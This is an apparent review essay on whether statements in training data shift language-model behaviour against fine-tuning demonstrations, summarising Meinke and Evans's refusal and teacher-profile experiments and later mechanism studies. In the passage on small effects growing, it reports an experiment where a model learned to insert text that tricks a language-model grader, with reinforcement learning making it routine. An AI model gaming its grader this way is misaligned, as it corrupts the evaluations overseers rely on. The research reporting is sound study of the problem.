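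The method estimates what would happen to a quantity f, such as the log-odds of "Female" for Italy, if a training example z had slightly more weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on the example. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which the loss on z increases fastest, so training on z pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into an estimated movement, which is larger where the rest of the training data offers less resistance. Multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ gives the resulting change in f. For a large model H is far too big to compute, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC.

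Grosse and colleagues acknowledged earlier findings that influence functions predict the results of retraining poorly for neural networks, and that they better approximate a small adjustment around the finished model. They also analysed only pretrained models, searched only part of the pretraining data and considered only some of the parameters. They found that a training text had almost no influence unless phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If so, "There are scarcely any male teachers in Italy" should have little influence on a model's response to the prompt "Teacher from Italy:", because the country comes last.

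*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) uses the method to compare the documents that influence factual answers with those that influence mathematical ones. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and many of them showed how to do the calculation. The study counts both general descriptions of a method and worked examples as procedural, so it doesn't compare the influence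 of statements with that of demonstrations. It also covers only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data.

Recent checks against retraining give mixed results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. They tested whether influence functions picked out those sentences for facts that only the models trained with them had learned. Supporting sentences scored higher than others on average, but at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half. A search for the source of a model's answers about Italian teachers might therefore return many sentences that mention Italy but not teachers.

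Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction more directly for fine-tuning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They selected the 2.5% of training examples whose scores predicted the largest effect on how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects across four open models, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in these examples changed the behaviour consistently, and by more than rewriting those in random examples. The scores identified examples worth changing but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them, which is the kind of effect the DAE measures.

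Methods for measuring influence can disagree even when neither uses approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the influence of an example depends on which behaviour one measures, how one changes the data and how the model then trains. In a model simple enough for exact calculation, they got different rankings of the same examples when they measured a logit instead of the loss. The DAE measures how the log-odds of two answers change when all the statements are left out at once and the complete fine-tuning run is repeated. An influence score for a single paraphrase measures only the effect of that paraphrase, so a low score for each of 200 paraphrases would not show that they had little effect together.

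Retraining remains the more direct test when researchers have enough compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its influence scores by retraining. Fine-tuning on a few hundred profiles takes far less compute, so Meinke and Evans could run the comparison instead of estimating its result.

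## Experiments on medical refusals and teacher profiles

Meinke and Evans ran two main experiments, one on a chat assistant and one on six base models of different sizes, and a third using weather reports. In both main experiments, adding statements to the fine-tuning data moved the models' answers in the stated direction, though usually not far.

### An assistant that refuses medical questions

The first experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open model that Meta had trained to act as an assistant. Meinke and Evans listed 16 body parts and 16 everyday objects. For each one, GPT-4 filled in a question template that suited both lists, producing questions like "How can I deal with an ear that's infected?" and "How can I deal with a chair that's broken?" GPT-4 also wrote a one-sentence reply to each question, either a "Sorry" refusal for a body part or "Sure" with some advice for an object.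 Since the questions all had the same form, Llama had to use the topic to choose the reply.

Each run held out four body parts and four objects at random, leaving 24 demonstrations. About 1,600 statements covered the eight held-out topics, with 200 phrasings for each. They told assistants to answer questions about two of the body parts, against the pattern in the demonstrations, and to refuse questions about the other two. The four objects were split the same way.

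The statements were plain sentences with no chat formatting. GPT-4 had instructions to put the topic early, as in "When questioned about [TOPIC], chat bots should always refuse to answer." The topic also comes before the reply in the test, so the word-order problem that Grosse and colleagues found should be smaller here.

The models that saw only demonstrations learned the pattern well, preferring the right first word 95% of the time on held-out topics. The median probability of "Sure" was 89% for objects and 1% for body parts. Twelve refusals are few examples for learning such a firm rule, and some of the caution about medical questions may have come from Llama-2 7B Chat's earlier safety training.

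Adding the statements moved the log-odds by an average of 0.58 ± 0.36 nats (95% confidence interval) over 20 runs. Meinke and Evans also ran a sign test, which counts how many runs moved in the stated direction and ignores the size of each effect. It gave p = 0.1%, which corresponds to 17 of the 20 runs moving in that direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even so, the effect is small. Raising the probability of "Sure" for a body part from 1% to 50% would take a shift of 4.6 nats, about eight times as large. The same effect would be easier to see for objects, where statements in favour of refusing would lower the probability of "Sure" from 89% to 82%. If full trust in a statement meant swapping the rates for objects and body parts, the implied trust r would be about 0.01 for the body part and 0.08 for the object. These figures assume that the statements shifted both kinds of topic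 equally, which can't be confirmed from the published average.

### Teachers from Europe and Africa

The GPT-3 models that Meinke and Evans wanted to compare were base models, so for the second experiment they chose a task that didn't depend on a chat assistant, writing short profiles of teachers. To make each of the 300 demonstrations, a program picked Europe or Africa at random, then a country on that continent, then a gender. In half of the runs, a European teacher had an 80% chance of being a man and an African teacher had a 20% chance. In the other half, the percentages were reversed. GPT-4 filled in the name, the age and a sentence of description.

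With roughly 150 profiles per continent, most countries appeared only a few times. A model could hardly learn the ratio for each country separately, so it had to pool countries from the same continent. All the models did this, roughly reproducing the 80% and 20% rates for countries they had not seen after training on profiles alone.

The statements described teachers as mostly women in three of the six held-out countries and mostly men in the other three. GPT-4 again wrote 200 phrasings for each direction. About half used the claim that almost all teachers in the country were of one gender, and the rest that almost none were of the other. The words for men and women therefore appeared about equally often with the country's name, so simple word association is a less likely explanation for any effect.

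Meinke and Evans fine-tuned four GPT-3 models and two Llama-2 models. The table gives the average effect of the statements about held-out countries. The last two columns use the formula for r from the discussion of an ideal learner to show what that effect means for a country where the pattern gives the stated answer a probability of 20%.

| Model | Parameters | Effect in nats | New probability, starting from 20% | Implied r |
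|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% | 0.08 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% | 0.09 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% | 0.14 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% | 0.45 |
| Llama-2 13B | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% | 0.29 |

By this measure, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as if the statement had a one in seven chance of being true, and Llama-2 7B as if the chance were almost one in two.

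The weights are only an illustration, because they treat an average over six countries as if it came from the two where statement and pattern conflict. Suppose a learner gives all six sets of statements the same weight, r = 0.14, and starts from 50% for the Asian countries, which have no pattern. Its log-odds would move by 0.53 nats for the conflicting countries, 0.22 for the Asian ones and 0.09 for those where the statement agrees with the pattern, an average of only 0.28. This learner would need r ≈ 0.27 to produce the largest GPT-3 model's average of 0.52, and r ≈ 0.76 to match Llama-2 7B. A real model may not weight all the statements equally. It could accept one about an Asian country and largely ignore one that goes against a pattern, and then its weight in a real conflict would be lower.

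The gap between the two model families makes it seem unlikely that both are close to ideal learners. They had the same kind of evidence, but the Llama-2 model gave the statements about three times as much weight. Two ideal learners could differ that much if pretraining had left them with very different expectations about unsourced sentences, but it seems more likely that one family absorbed the sentences better during fine-tuning.

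### Does the effect grow with model size?

Meinke and Evans had expected larger models to rely more on statements, because accuracy in the chatbot experiments had risen with size. The teacher task shows only a weak trend. The largest GPT-3 model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and its effect is 0.21 nats larger, with a dip at 1.3 billion parameters. When the training data also included realised statements, there was hardly any trend, with the smallest model scoring 0.61 and the largest 0.64.

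Even the 0.21 may be noise. Meinke and Evans also compared davinci with davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for it, using four davinci runs instead of the main table's eight. Those four runs averaged 0.69 ± 0.24. If they belong to the original eight, the other four must have averaged about 0.35. Two halves of the same experiment on the same model would then differ by 0.34 nats, as much as the best and worst GPT-3 models in the table. Davinci-002 scored 0.46 ± 0.39, so this comparison doesn't show progress between generations either.

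Llama-2 7B and GPT-3 curie are nearly the same size, yet the effect was four times as large in Llama-2 7B. Within the Llama-2 family, the larger model had the smaller effect. Something other than the number of parameters must therefore matter a good deal, but the experiment doesn't show what. Meta trained Llama-2 on several times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3. The fine-tuning also differed. Meinke and Evans trained all the parameters of the Llama-2 models themselves, in four passes over the data, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the GPT-3 models, and the paper doesn't report the settings. More intensive fine-tuning could plausibly make a model absorb the statements better, so the difference between the families may partly reflect how they were fine-tuned.

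The refusal task offers a hint of this. Llama-2 7B Chat was trained for a single pass over its data and showed an effect of 0.58 nats, compared with 1.46 for Llama-2 7B in the teacher task. The tasks and models also differ, so the number of passes is only one possible explanation.

The chatbot results may also overstate the benefit of size, since larger models were better at the tasks themselves. In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk from the same month as the paper, Evans (2023) reported that after a rough correction for this, the models' ability to act on descriptions from training did not improve much with scale. Evans said he would like a more rigorous correction, but this one makes the results of the two experiments more similar.

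### How reassuring is a small effect?

Meinke and Evans conclude that the effect is real but small. They described it more modestly over time, calling it "clear and systematic" in the abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and "subtle but systematic" in the later paper. They write that a shift of the size found on the refusal task would have little practical consequence by itself.

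Meinke and Evans were mainly interested in safety. A developer may fine-tune and test a model on thousands of examples of good behaviour, and the model might still act differently in a new situation because of a statement in its training data. If the influence of such statements grew steeply with model size, demonstrations would become a poorer guide to how the largest models behave. They found no clear growth, so they saw no cause for concern at the time, but they recommended that researchers keep checking as models improve.

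The qualification "at the time" matters because the largest model in the comparison was a version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and a flat trend across weak models is poor evidence about much stronger ones. If a model can barely combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps, a sentence about Italy may have little effect on its teacher profiles because the model can't make much use of it. A later model could overcome that limit even if the earlier models showed no trend in that direction.

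An average effect of 0.58 nats over eight topics could come from eight small shifts, or from one large shift and seven near zero. The second case would be worse for a developer who wants an assistant never to give advice on some subject.

A small tendency can also grow if later training rewards it. In his talk, Evans described a preliminary experiment in which his group fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a model being graded by another language model can get a high score by inserting text that tricks the grader. The group then asked the model for film reviews and told it that a language model would score them. It tried the trick 4% of the time, whereas a model not trained on the statements never did. Reinforcement learning with the real grader soon made the trick the model's usual response. The rate of German film reviews in the chatbot study rose in a similar way. Neither experiment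 tested statements that conflicted with demonstrations.

However, both of Meinke and Evans's tasks were easy in one respect. The model already said "Sure" to questions about chairs and wrote profiles of women from the other continent, so the statements only had to change how often it gave these answers in a particular case. Meinke and Evans left open whether a statement could produce behaviour that appears in no demonstration when the demonstrations show the opposite, which seems harder.

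### Newer and larger models

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The GPT-4o experiments by Imran and colleagues come from that period, but the demonstrations agreed with the chatbot descriptions, so the experiments did not test a conflict.

The closest thing to a replication is a study of midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the final fine-tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one version of each model on documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules with no mention of cost, and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents. It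 was then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the price always led to the same choice. In tests where they led to different choices, the charter version followed its documents 90% of the time and the cost version 92%.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with examples that contradicted the documents. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. In conversation, the charter model could still describe the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change.

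This test was harsher than the teacher task, which may explain why statements look much weaker here. The 164 examples directly contradicted the documents on the same kind of decision as the test, whereas Meinke and Evans never showed their models a teacher from the country in question. The other 98% of the demonstrations fitted both motives, so they gave no reason to prefer either. An ideal learner predicting the clerk's choices might well revise its predictions after 164 examples that all supported the same motive.

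Another experiment by Baines and colleagues is closer to the case of the Italian teachers. The charter contains seven rules for choosing a crew, but only five of them ever decided the outcome in the demonstrations. The documents covered all seven. When the right choice depended on one of the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figure rose from 26% to 37%. These gains are about 1.6 and 0.5 nats in log-odds, which happen to be close to the effects for Llama-2 7B and the largest GPT-3 model in the teacher task.

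But many of the documents contained worked examples, unlike Meinke and Evans's statements. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with an equal amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. Statements alone therefore accounted for only part of the gains, even with millions of tokens of text.

In the midtraining results, the effect of model size looks more like a threshold than a steady rise. The documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B's choices at any amount Baines and colleagues tried, up to 50 million tokens. Models from 12 billion to 110 billion parameters behaved broadly alike. The documents determined their choices when the demonstrations were ambiguous, but a few conflicting examples mostly undid this effect. Most conditions had only one training run, and the models came from different families, as in the 2023 comparison. The threshold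 also can't be general, because GPT-3 models far below 4 billion parameters did respond to statements about teachers.

Whether a model can reason in writing before it answers may matter more than its size. Nguyen and colleagues prompted current language models with descriptions and demonstrations of a regression task, and told them how precise and reliable the descriptions were. Every model made far too little use of very precise descriptions when it answered without written reasoning, but most came close to the ideal predictor when they could reason first. When one description in ten was about the wrong task, the three models tested with reasoning also relied less on a description that the demonstrations contradicted.

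Those models had the text in their context, which is a large advantage over having seen it only in training. Still, the result suggests how repeating the teacher task could mislead. Meinke and Evans took their probabilities from the first word of the answer, so their models could not recall a statement and reason about it in writing before answering. A current model tested the same way might show only a small effect from the statement, yet follow it when allowed to reason first.

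### Applicants with unfamiliar profiles

Meinke and Evans also connect these results to fairness. They expect people to use language models for health and financial advice and for tasks such as assessing job applications. A model will eventually encounter a combination of attributes that is missing from its fine-tuning data, such as the first person with a certain demographic profile to apply for a certain job. It could assess this applicant based on similar people in the data or on general statements from pretraining. They note that most earlier research looked at the first possibility.

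Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions, after checking that they treated every group alike. The records include no nurses from one country, but the pretraining text contains claims that nurses from there are badly trained. The hospital would find nothing wrong in its check, but the claims could still lower the model's assessment of the first applicant from that country. The Italian teacher is a simple version of this applicant. Statements can also make a model fairer. A sentence explaining that a foreign diploma is equivalent to a local one might correct a poor guess from the records.

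The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in practice. They used hundreds of sentences on a single point, placed in the same fine-tuning set as the demonstrations, whereas a claim from pretraining would be one among a great many, some of which contradict it. But a small effect matters more in hiring than for the medical assistant, because many hiring decisions are close. An effect of 0.18 nats, the weakest in the teacher task, hardly changes a probability of 1%, but it would raise a 50% chance of rejection to 54%, or about 45 more rejections per thousand borderline applicants.

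## Does the model use the meaning of a statement or only its words?

The teacher results may not require the model to understand the statements. Meinke and Evans told a model that almost all Italian teachers are women by training it on 200 sentences that contain "Italy" along with words such as "female" and "women". A language model learns which words tend to follow which, so after this training it should give "Female" a higher probability whenever "Italy" is in the prompt. It would then write more profiles of Italian women even if it had learned nothing about Italian schools. Scrambled sentences containing the same words might have worked nearly as well.

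Earlier work gives this explanation some support. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) tests whether a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" uses the word "born" or just picks a place that often appears near Obama's name. Retraining a model on altered text would have taken too much compute, so the study applied causal inference to existing data. It found evidence that models do take such shortcuts, favouring words that often appear with the person regardless of the relation, or with the phrase regardless of the person. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models trained on ordinary narrative text more readily learn which words occur together than the fact that connects them. Text that only implied the fact taught it better, because knowing which words occur together does not help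 to predict such text.

To guard against word association, Meinke and Evans phrased about half of the statements negatively, so that words for men and for women appear about equally often near the country's name. This may not be enough, because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, so the words after the country's name matter most. In the few templates that Meinke and Evans print, the affirmative ones put the country before the gender word, as in "The vast majority of teachers in Italy are men", while the only negative one, "There are scarcely any male teachers present in Italy", puts it after. If the other templates mostly follow this pattern, the gender words that come after "Italy" mostly match the stated gender, and word association could still explain the effect.

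Models also handle negation badly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" The paper tested prompts, but a similar failure during training would weaken the statements' effect. Suppose each affirmative sentence pushes the model a fixed distance towards the stated gender, and each negative sentence pushes it equally far, but in the wrong direction if the model misses the negation. If the model misses a share m of the negations, the total push is 1 − m times what it would be with perfect understanding. Failure rates of 37% and 71% would leave 63% and 29% of the effect, and a model that missed every negation would show none. A small positive effect is therefore consistent with a model that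 understands the sentences imperfectly.

### Four controls

Meinke and Evans also ran four variations of the experiment, each of which breaks a link between the words of the statements and the words of the test. The table gives the average effect, in nats, of adding statements about held-out countries, alongside the original result.

| Version | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
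|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Test on capital cities | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45* | 0.30* |
| Statements without "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06* | 0.37* |
| Name before gender | – | – | – | – | 0.87* | – |

Figures with an asterisk come from four training runs and the others from eight. Meinke and Evans report that nearly all the effects differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The effect of 0.02 is almost certainly an exception.

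The first control reused the trained models with prompts for teachers from capital cities, such as "Teacher from Rome:". The training data contained no profiles from cities, but the models still wrote them in the usual format. No statement mentions Rome, so a learned link between "Italy" and "female" can't affect the answer unless the model connects Rome with Italy. The largest GPT-3 model kept 60% of its original effect. The three smaller GPT-3 models had effects of about 0.1 nats, which would raise a probability of 20% to only about 22%, and Llama-2 7B lost three quarters of its effect. Some loss would be reasonable even with perfect understanding, because a capital can differ from the rest of its country.

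The second control reversed this. Each new statement named one of the country's four or five largest cities, chosen at random, and the test prompt named the country. Meinke and Evans acknowledge that a country's figures don't follow logically from those for its cities, but the cities' figures are a reasonable guide. Every model shifted in the stated direction, with no clear trend by size. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model showed a larger effect here than in the original experiment, although the inference is harder. This is probably noise, which suggests that small differences between the models mean little.

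In the third control, the statements used "man", "men", "woman" and "women" instead of "male" and "female", so the word that begins a profile never appeared in a statement. The effect on the smallest GPT-3 model fell from 0.31 to 0.02, so matching identical words may explain all of that model's effect in the original experiment. Two thirds of the effect remained in the largest GPT-3 model and nearly three quarters in Llama-2 7B.

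In this control, the effect also grows most clearly with the size of the GPT-3 model. But the growth mostly disappears when the training data include realised statements, with effects of 0.31, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.38 from the smallest model to the largest. One possible reason is that the dataset then contains both sentences about men teaching in Spain and profiles of Spanish men, and even a small model could learn from these that "men" in a sentence goes with "Male" in a profile.

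In the fourth control, the profiles gave the teacher's name before the gender. Most names reveal a gender, so the model in effect picks one before it reaches the word "Male" or "Female". If the statements only made the word "Female" more likely, the model would often have written a man's name by then. Llama-2 7B still had an effect of 0.87 nats, 60% of the original.

That result is the least secure of the four. Meinke and Evans tested only one model, and their text describes one training run per dataset, although their results table lists four runs. They also extracted the gender word and not the name, so a profile beginning "Marco Rossi, Female" would have counted as a woman. They don't report how often the name and the gender word disagreed. If this happened often, word matching could explain some of this effect too.

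### Associations between related words

The controls rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model only matches words, at least for the larger models. The refusal experiment also suggests that more than word matching is involved. Its statements are about refusing or agreeing to answer, while the test compares "Sorry" with "Sure", so the model has few words to match.

A model could still pass all four controls through subtler word associations, without processing any sentence as a claim. Language models represent related words in similar ways, so training that links "Italy" with "women" should also link it, more weakly, with "Female" and with women's names. Because "Rome" is related to "Italy", it should pick up some of the same associations. This explanation predicts the smaller effects in the controls, but so does imperfect reasoning.

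Each control also leaves other links in place, since the statements about cities could still contain "female" and the statements without "female" still named the country. Nobody seems to have published a version with both changes. If their reductions in the effect multiplied, the effect in the largest GPT-3 model would be about 0.15 nats, which might be too small to detect in eight runs.

Training only on negative sentences that name the country first would test this more directly. After training on "In Italy, male teachers are scarce", word association of any kind would lead the model to produce more male teachers, whereas understanding would lead it to produce more female ones. The published averages combine affirmative and negative sentences, so they can't be used to distinguish word association from understanding.

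Association and inference may be harder to separate than this debate assumes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models draw both correct and false conclusions from new facts through the same mechanism, which is associating concepts. In their experiments, even a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with one layer and one attention head learned to draw such conclusions from few examples, whether the connection was causal or a coincidence. They did not set statements against a pattern, but their result suggests that association may be enough for a model to apply a statement about Italy to Rome. The controls would then be evidence that the model associates concepts and not only words, which the sceptic doesn't grant, but they wouldn't show that it reasons from a claim.

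### Priming

A model can use a newly learned word in response to prompts that have no logical connection with the text it learned the word from. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*. They trained models on one short text at a time from a set of 1,320, many of them bizarre. After learning one that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

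Sun and colleagues measured priming by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over prompts on the same theme, such as colours. Priming depended on how unlikely the keyword was in the new text before training. There was very little priming if the model had given the keyword a probability above about one in a thousand. This relationship appeared after three presentations of a text, but it was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

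Priming probably explains little of the teacher results, though it is close to the sceptic's explanation. "Women" is not a surprising word in a sentence about who teaches in a country. Priming also tends to push every prompt on a theme the same way, and a general rise in "Female" cancels out when a teacher run has statements in both directions. Priming would have to differ from country to country to produce the measured effect.

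Sun and colleagues also found ways to reduce priming while largely preserving the model's memory of the text. In PaLM 2, a Google model, discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates reduced priming by a median of 96%. The same step could be tried in the teacher task. If it removed the statements' effect on the profiles but the model could still recite the statements, the effect would look like priming. The mechanism behind priming is still unknown, and priming rose with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. In these experiments, the new text conflicted with what the model already knew, since "vermilion" displaced answers the model had been confident of. The experiments did not test text that conflicted with a pattern in demonstrations.

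### The reversal curse

A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't name Bob's wife, though word order should hardly matter if the model stored the statement's meaning. Researchers have called this the reversal curse since 2023, and it accounts for much of the failure on invented celebrities that Lampinen and colleagues found. The usual shorthand is that a model trained on "A is B" fails on "B is A", but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two terms does not always give a valid inverse. More precisely, the reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on a fact relating A to B to predict A from B under the inverse relation.

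Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that ordinary training still produced the reversal curse. Accuracy was near 0% on four sets of reversed facts, three tested with Gemma 3 4B and one with a small model trained from scratch. Training Gemma to fill in hidden words raised its accuracy to 45% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words, but the gains vanished if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely connected than unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model had probably stored the reverse as a second entry, instead of learning one fact that it could use in both directions.

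Models can partly overcome the curse without such training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that convey no new facts, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to the training data. A 1-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions rose from near zero to as much as 50%. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that training on forward facts alone leaves all the candidate names equally likely, and that the added sentences make the right one more likely. Next-word prediction therefore doesn't make the curse unavoidable, although ordinary data may rarely contain what models need to avoid it.

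The reversal curse resembles the word-order problem that Grosse and colleagues found with influence functions, and it matters for the negative sentences in the teacher task. If many of them end with the country's name, the affirmative sentences have most of the effect on the model, and balancing the two kinds protects less against word association than it appears to.

### Recall when answering or derivation in training

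Meinke and Evans describe two ways the statements could work partly through their meaning. The model could store the sentence about Italy, retrieve it while processing "Teacher from Italy:" and adjust its answer, without writing out any of these steps. Or it could work out the consequence during training and later retrieve only a conclusion about Italian teachers. Meinke and Evans thought the simplest possibility was that a model memorises the statements and recalls them at an intermediate layer, but they did not test this. The analysis by Shaki and colleagues favoured derivation during training for chains such as a < b < c.

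Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found good evidence of recall. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7b on facts about invented people, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and then asked it what language people speak in John Doe's city. They traced the answer through the network by estimating what would happen if they swapped single components between the original and fine-tuned models. Components that fine-tuning had not changed in any important way picked up the name from the question. Fine-tuning had stored the new fact in other components, which turned "John Doe" into "Tokyo". Later components used knowledge from pretraining to turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

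The model stored each fact in many layers, and different layers supported different inferences. When Feng and colleagues froze the first 24 layers during fine-tuning, the model learned the facts but did badly on questions like the one about John Doe's language, where the new fact is the first step. When they froze the last eight, it did badly on questions where the new fact is the second step, such as naming the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple after learning who is mayor of Tokyo.

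Both city controls in the teacher task are of this second type. In the first control, the model has to use old knowledge to get from Rome to Italy, then apply the new fact about Italy. In the second, it has to use old knowledge to get from Italy to its large cities, then apply the new facts about those cities. Feng and colleagues found this type harder even with no layers frozen. The correct answer was 1.8 places from the top on average, compared with 0 for the first type. That may be one reason the effects shrank so much in the city controls.

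A transplant experiment gives the clearest sign of recall. Feng and colleagues assigned a random animal to each city, then trained the model to match people with cities, and afterwards to match people with their cities' animals. (Generalisation was much poorer when the animals came first.) They added the weight changes from the second stage to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy then tended to give the animals that matched its own cities. The average rank of these answers improved from 9.1 to 1.1, compared with 8.4 when the weight changes came from a model trained only on the animals. The second stage had evidently taught the model how to use stored facts, along with some memorised answers.

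Retrieval can begin before the end of the prompt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) also moves weights from a fine-tuned model into the original, but separately for each word of the prompt. It identifies two routes. The model can add the new information while it processes a name, or look it up at the last word before the answer. Sometimes either route was enough, and sometimes the model needed both. In the teacher task, the first route would mean that the model adds information about Italy's teachers while it processes the word "Italy". That falls between the two possibilities Meinke and Evans describe, because the model retrieves something at answer time but need not retrieve a sentence.

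A model can also store words first and connect them with a meaning later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained the models on half of the pairs with a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average probability of the right answer for the other half rose from 0.18 to 0.79. It rose from 0 to 0.17 for new wordings of the question and did not change for unrelated questions. For one relation, authorship, one pair and one question were enough for 75% accuracy on new wordings.

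The symbol meant nothing while the model was memorising the pairs, so the model could not yet have learned what they implied about who was whose mother. The later training must have made the stored pairs usable. This weakens the sceptic's case in one respect, since evidence that a model has memorised mere words does not show that it can never use them meaningfully. Wu and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use a little extra training to give harmless memorised facts a malicious meaning.

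Other cases look more like derivation in training. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several earlier tasks, including one in which a model learns from distances that a codename stands for a real city. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In most tasks, the add-on shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Training a single vector directly had much the same effect. In a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Training had evidently given the model a general tendency towards caution, with no separate statement for it to look up.

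One constant shift can't explain the teacher results, because the same model has to move towards women for Italy and towards men for another country. A separate shift for each country's name could explain them. Similarly, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename in their codename experiments. However, their models learned from examples, with no statements about the answer.

None of these experiments on mechanism tested a statement that conflicted with a pattern in the data. Feng, Wu and their colleagues taught new facts that nothing else in the data contradicted, and Wang and colleagues used examples that were all consistent with each other. The experiments show what models can do with learned information, but models may behave differently when demonstrations suggest another answer.

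### Competition inside the model

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, may help explain why the demonstrations have such a strong influence. They took facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. After training the model on pairs like Paris and "crab", they tested whether it also chose "crab" for Munich. Across 11 models and 70 relations, this generalisation was strongest when a linear classifier could read the original fact from the model's internal activity, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. How well the model could recall the original fact predicted generalisation less accurately.

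The teacher profiles have the same structure, because the model extends a pattern from European countries it has seen to one it hasn't. If a country's continent is easy to read in this sense, the model should readily extend the pattern to Italy. A statement about Italy lacks this advantage and has to compete with a prediction the model makes easily. This is a conjecture about the teacher task, since Mehri and Schütze trained only on examples, without a statement that conflicted with them.

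The study closest to a real conflict is *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026). Pham and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the university they attended. The researchers also trained copies of the models without the contradictions for comparison. They then read each model's provisional answer layer by layer.

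In GPT-2 XL, the copies trained with and without contradictions became more certain at the same rate until layer 40 of 48. After that, the copy trained without contradictions kept becoming more certain, while the other became less certain as probability moved to the rival answer. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers. Replacing the output of a single attention layer with that of the copy trained without contradictions changed GPT-2 XL's answer in at most about a fifth of cases, and such interventions worked markedly less well for real people and events. Pham and colleagues found no components that settle conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits hold the two facts and compete.

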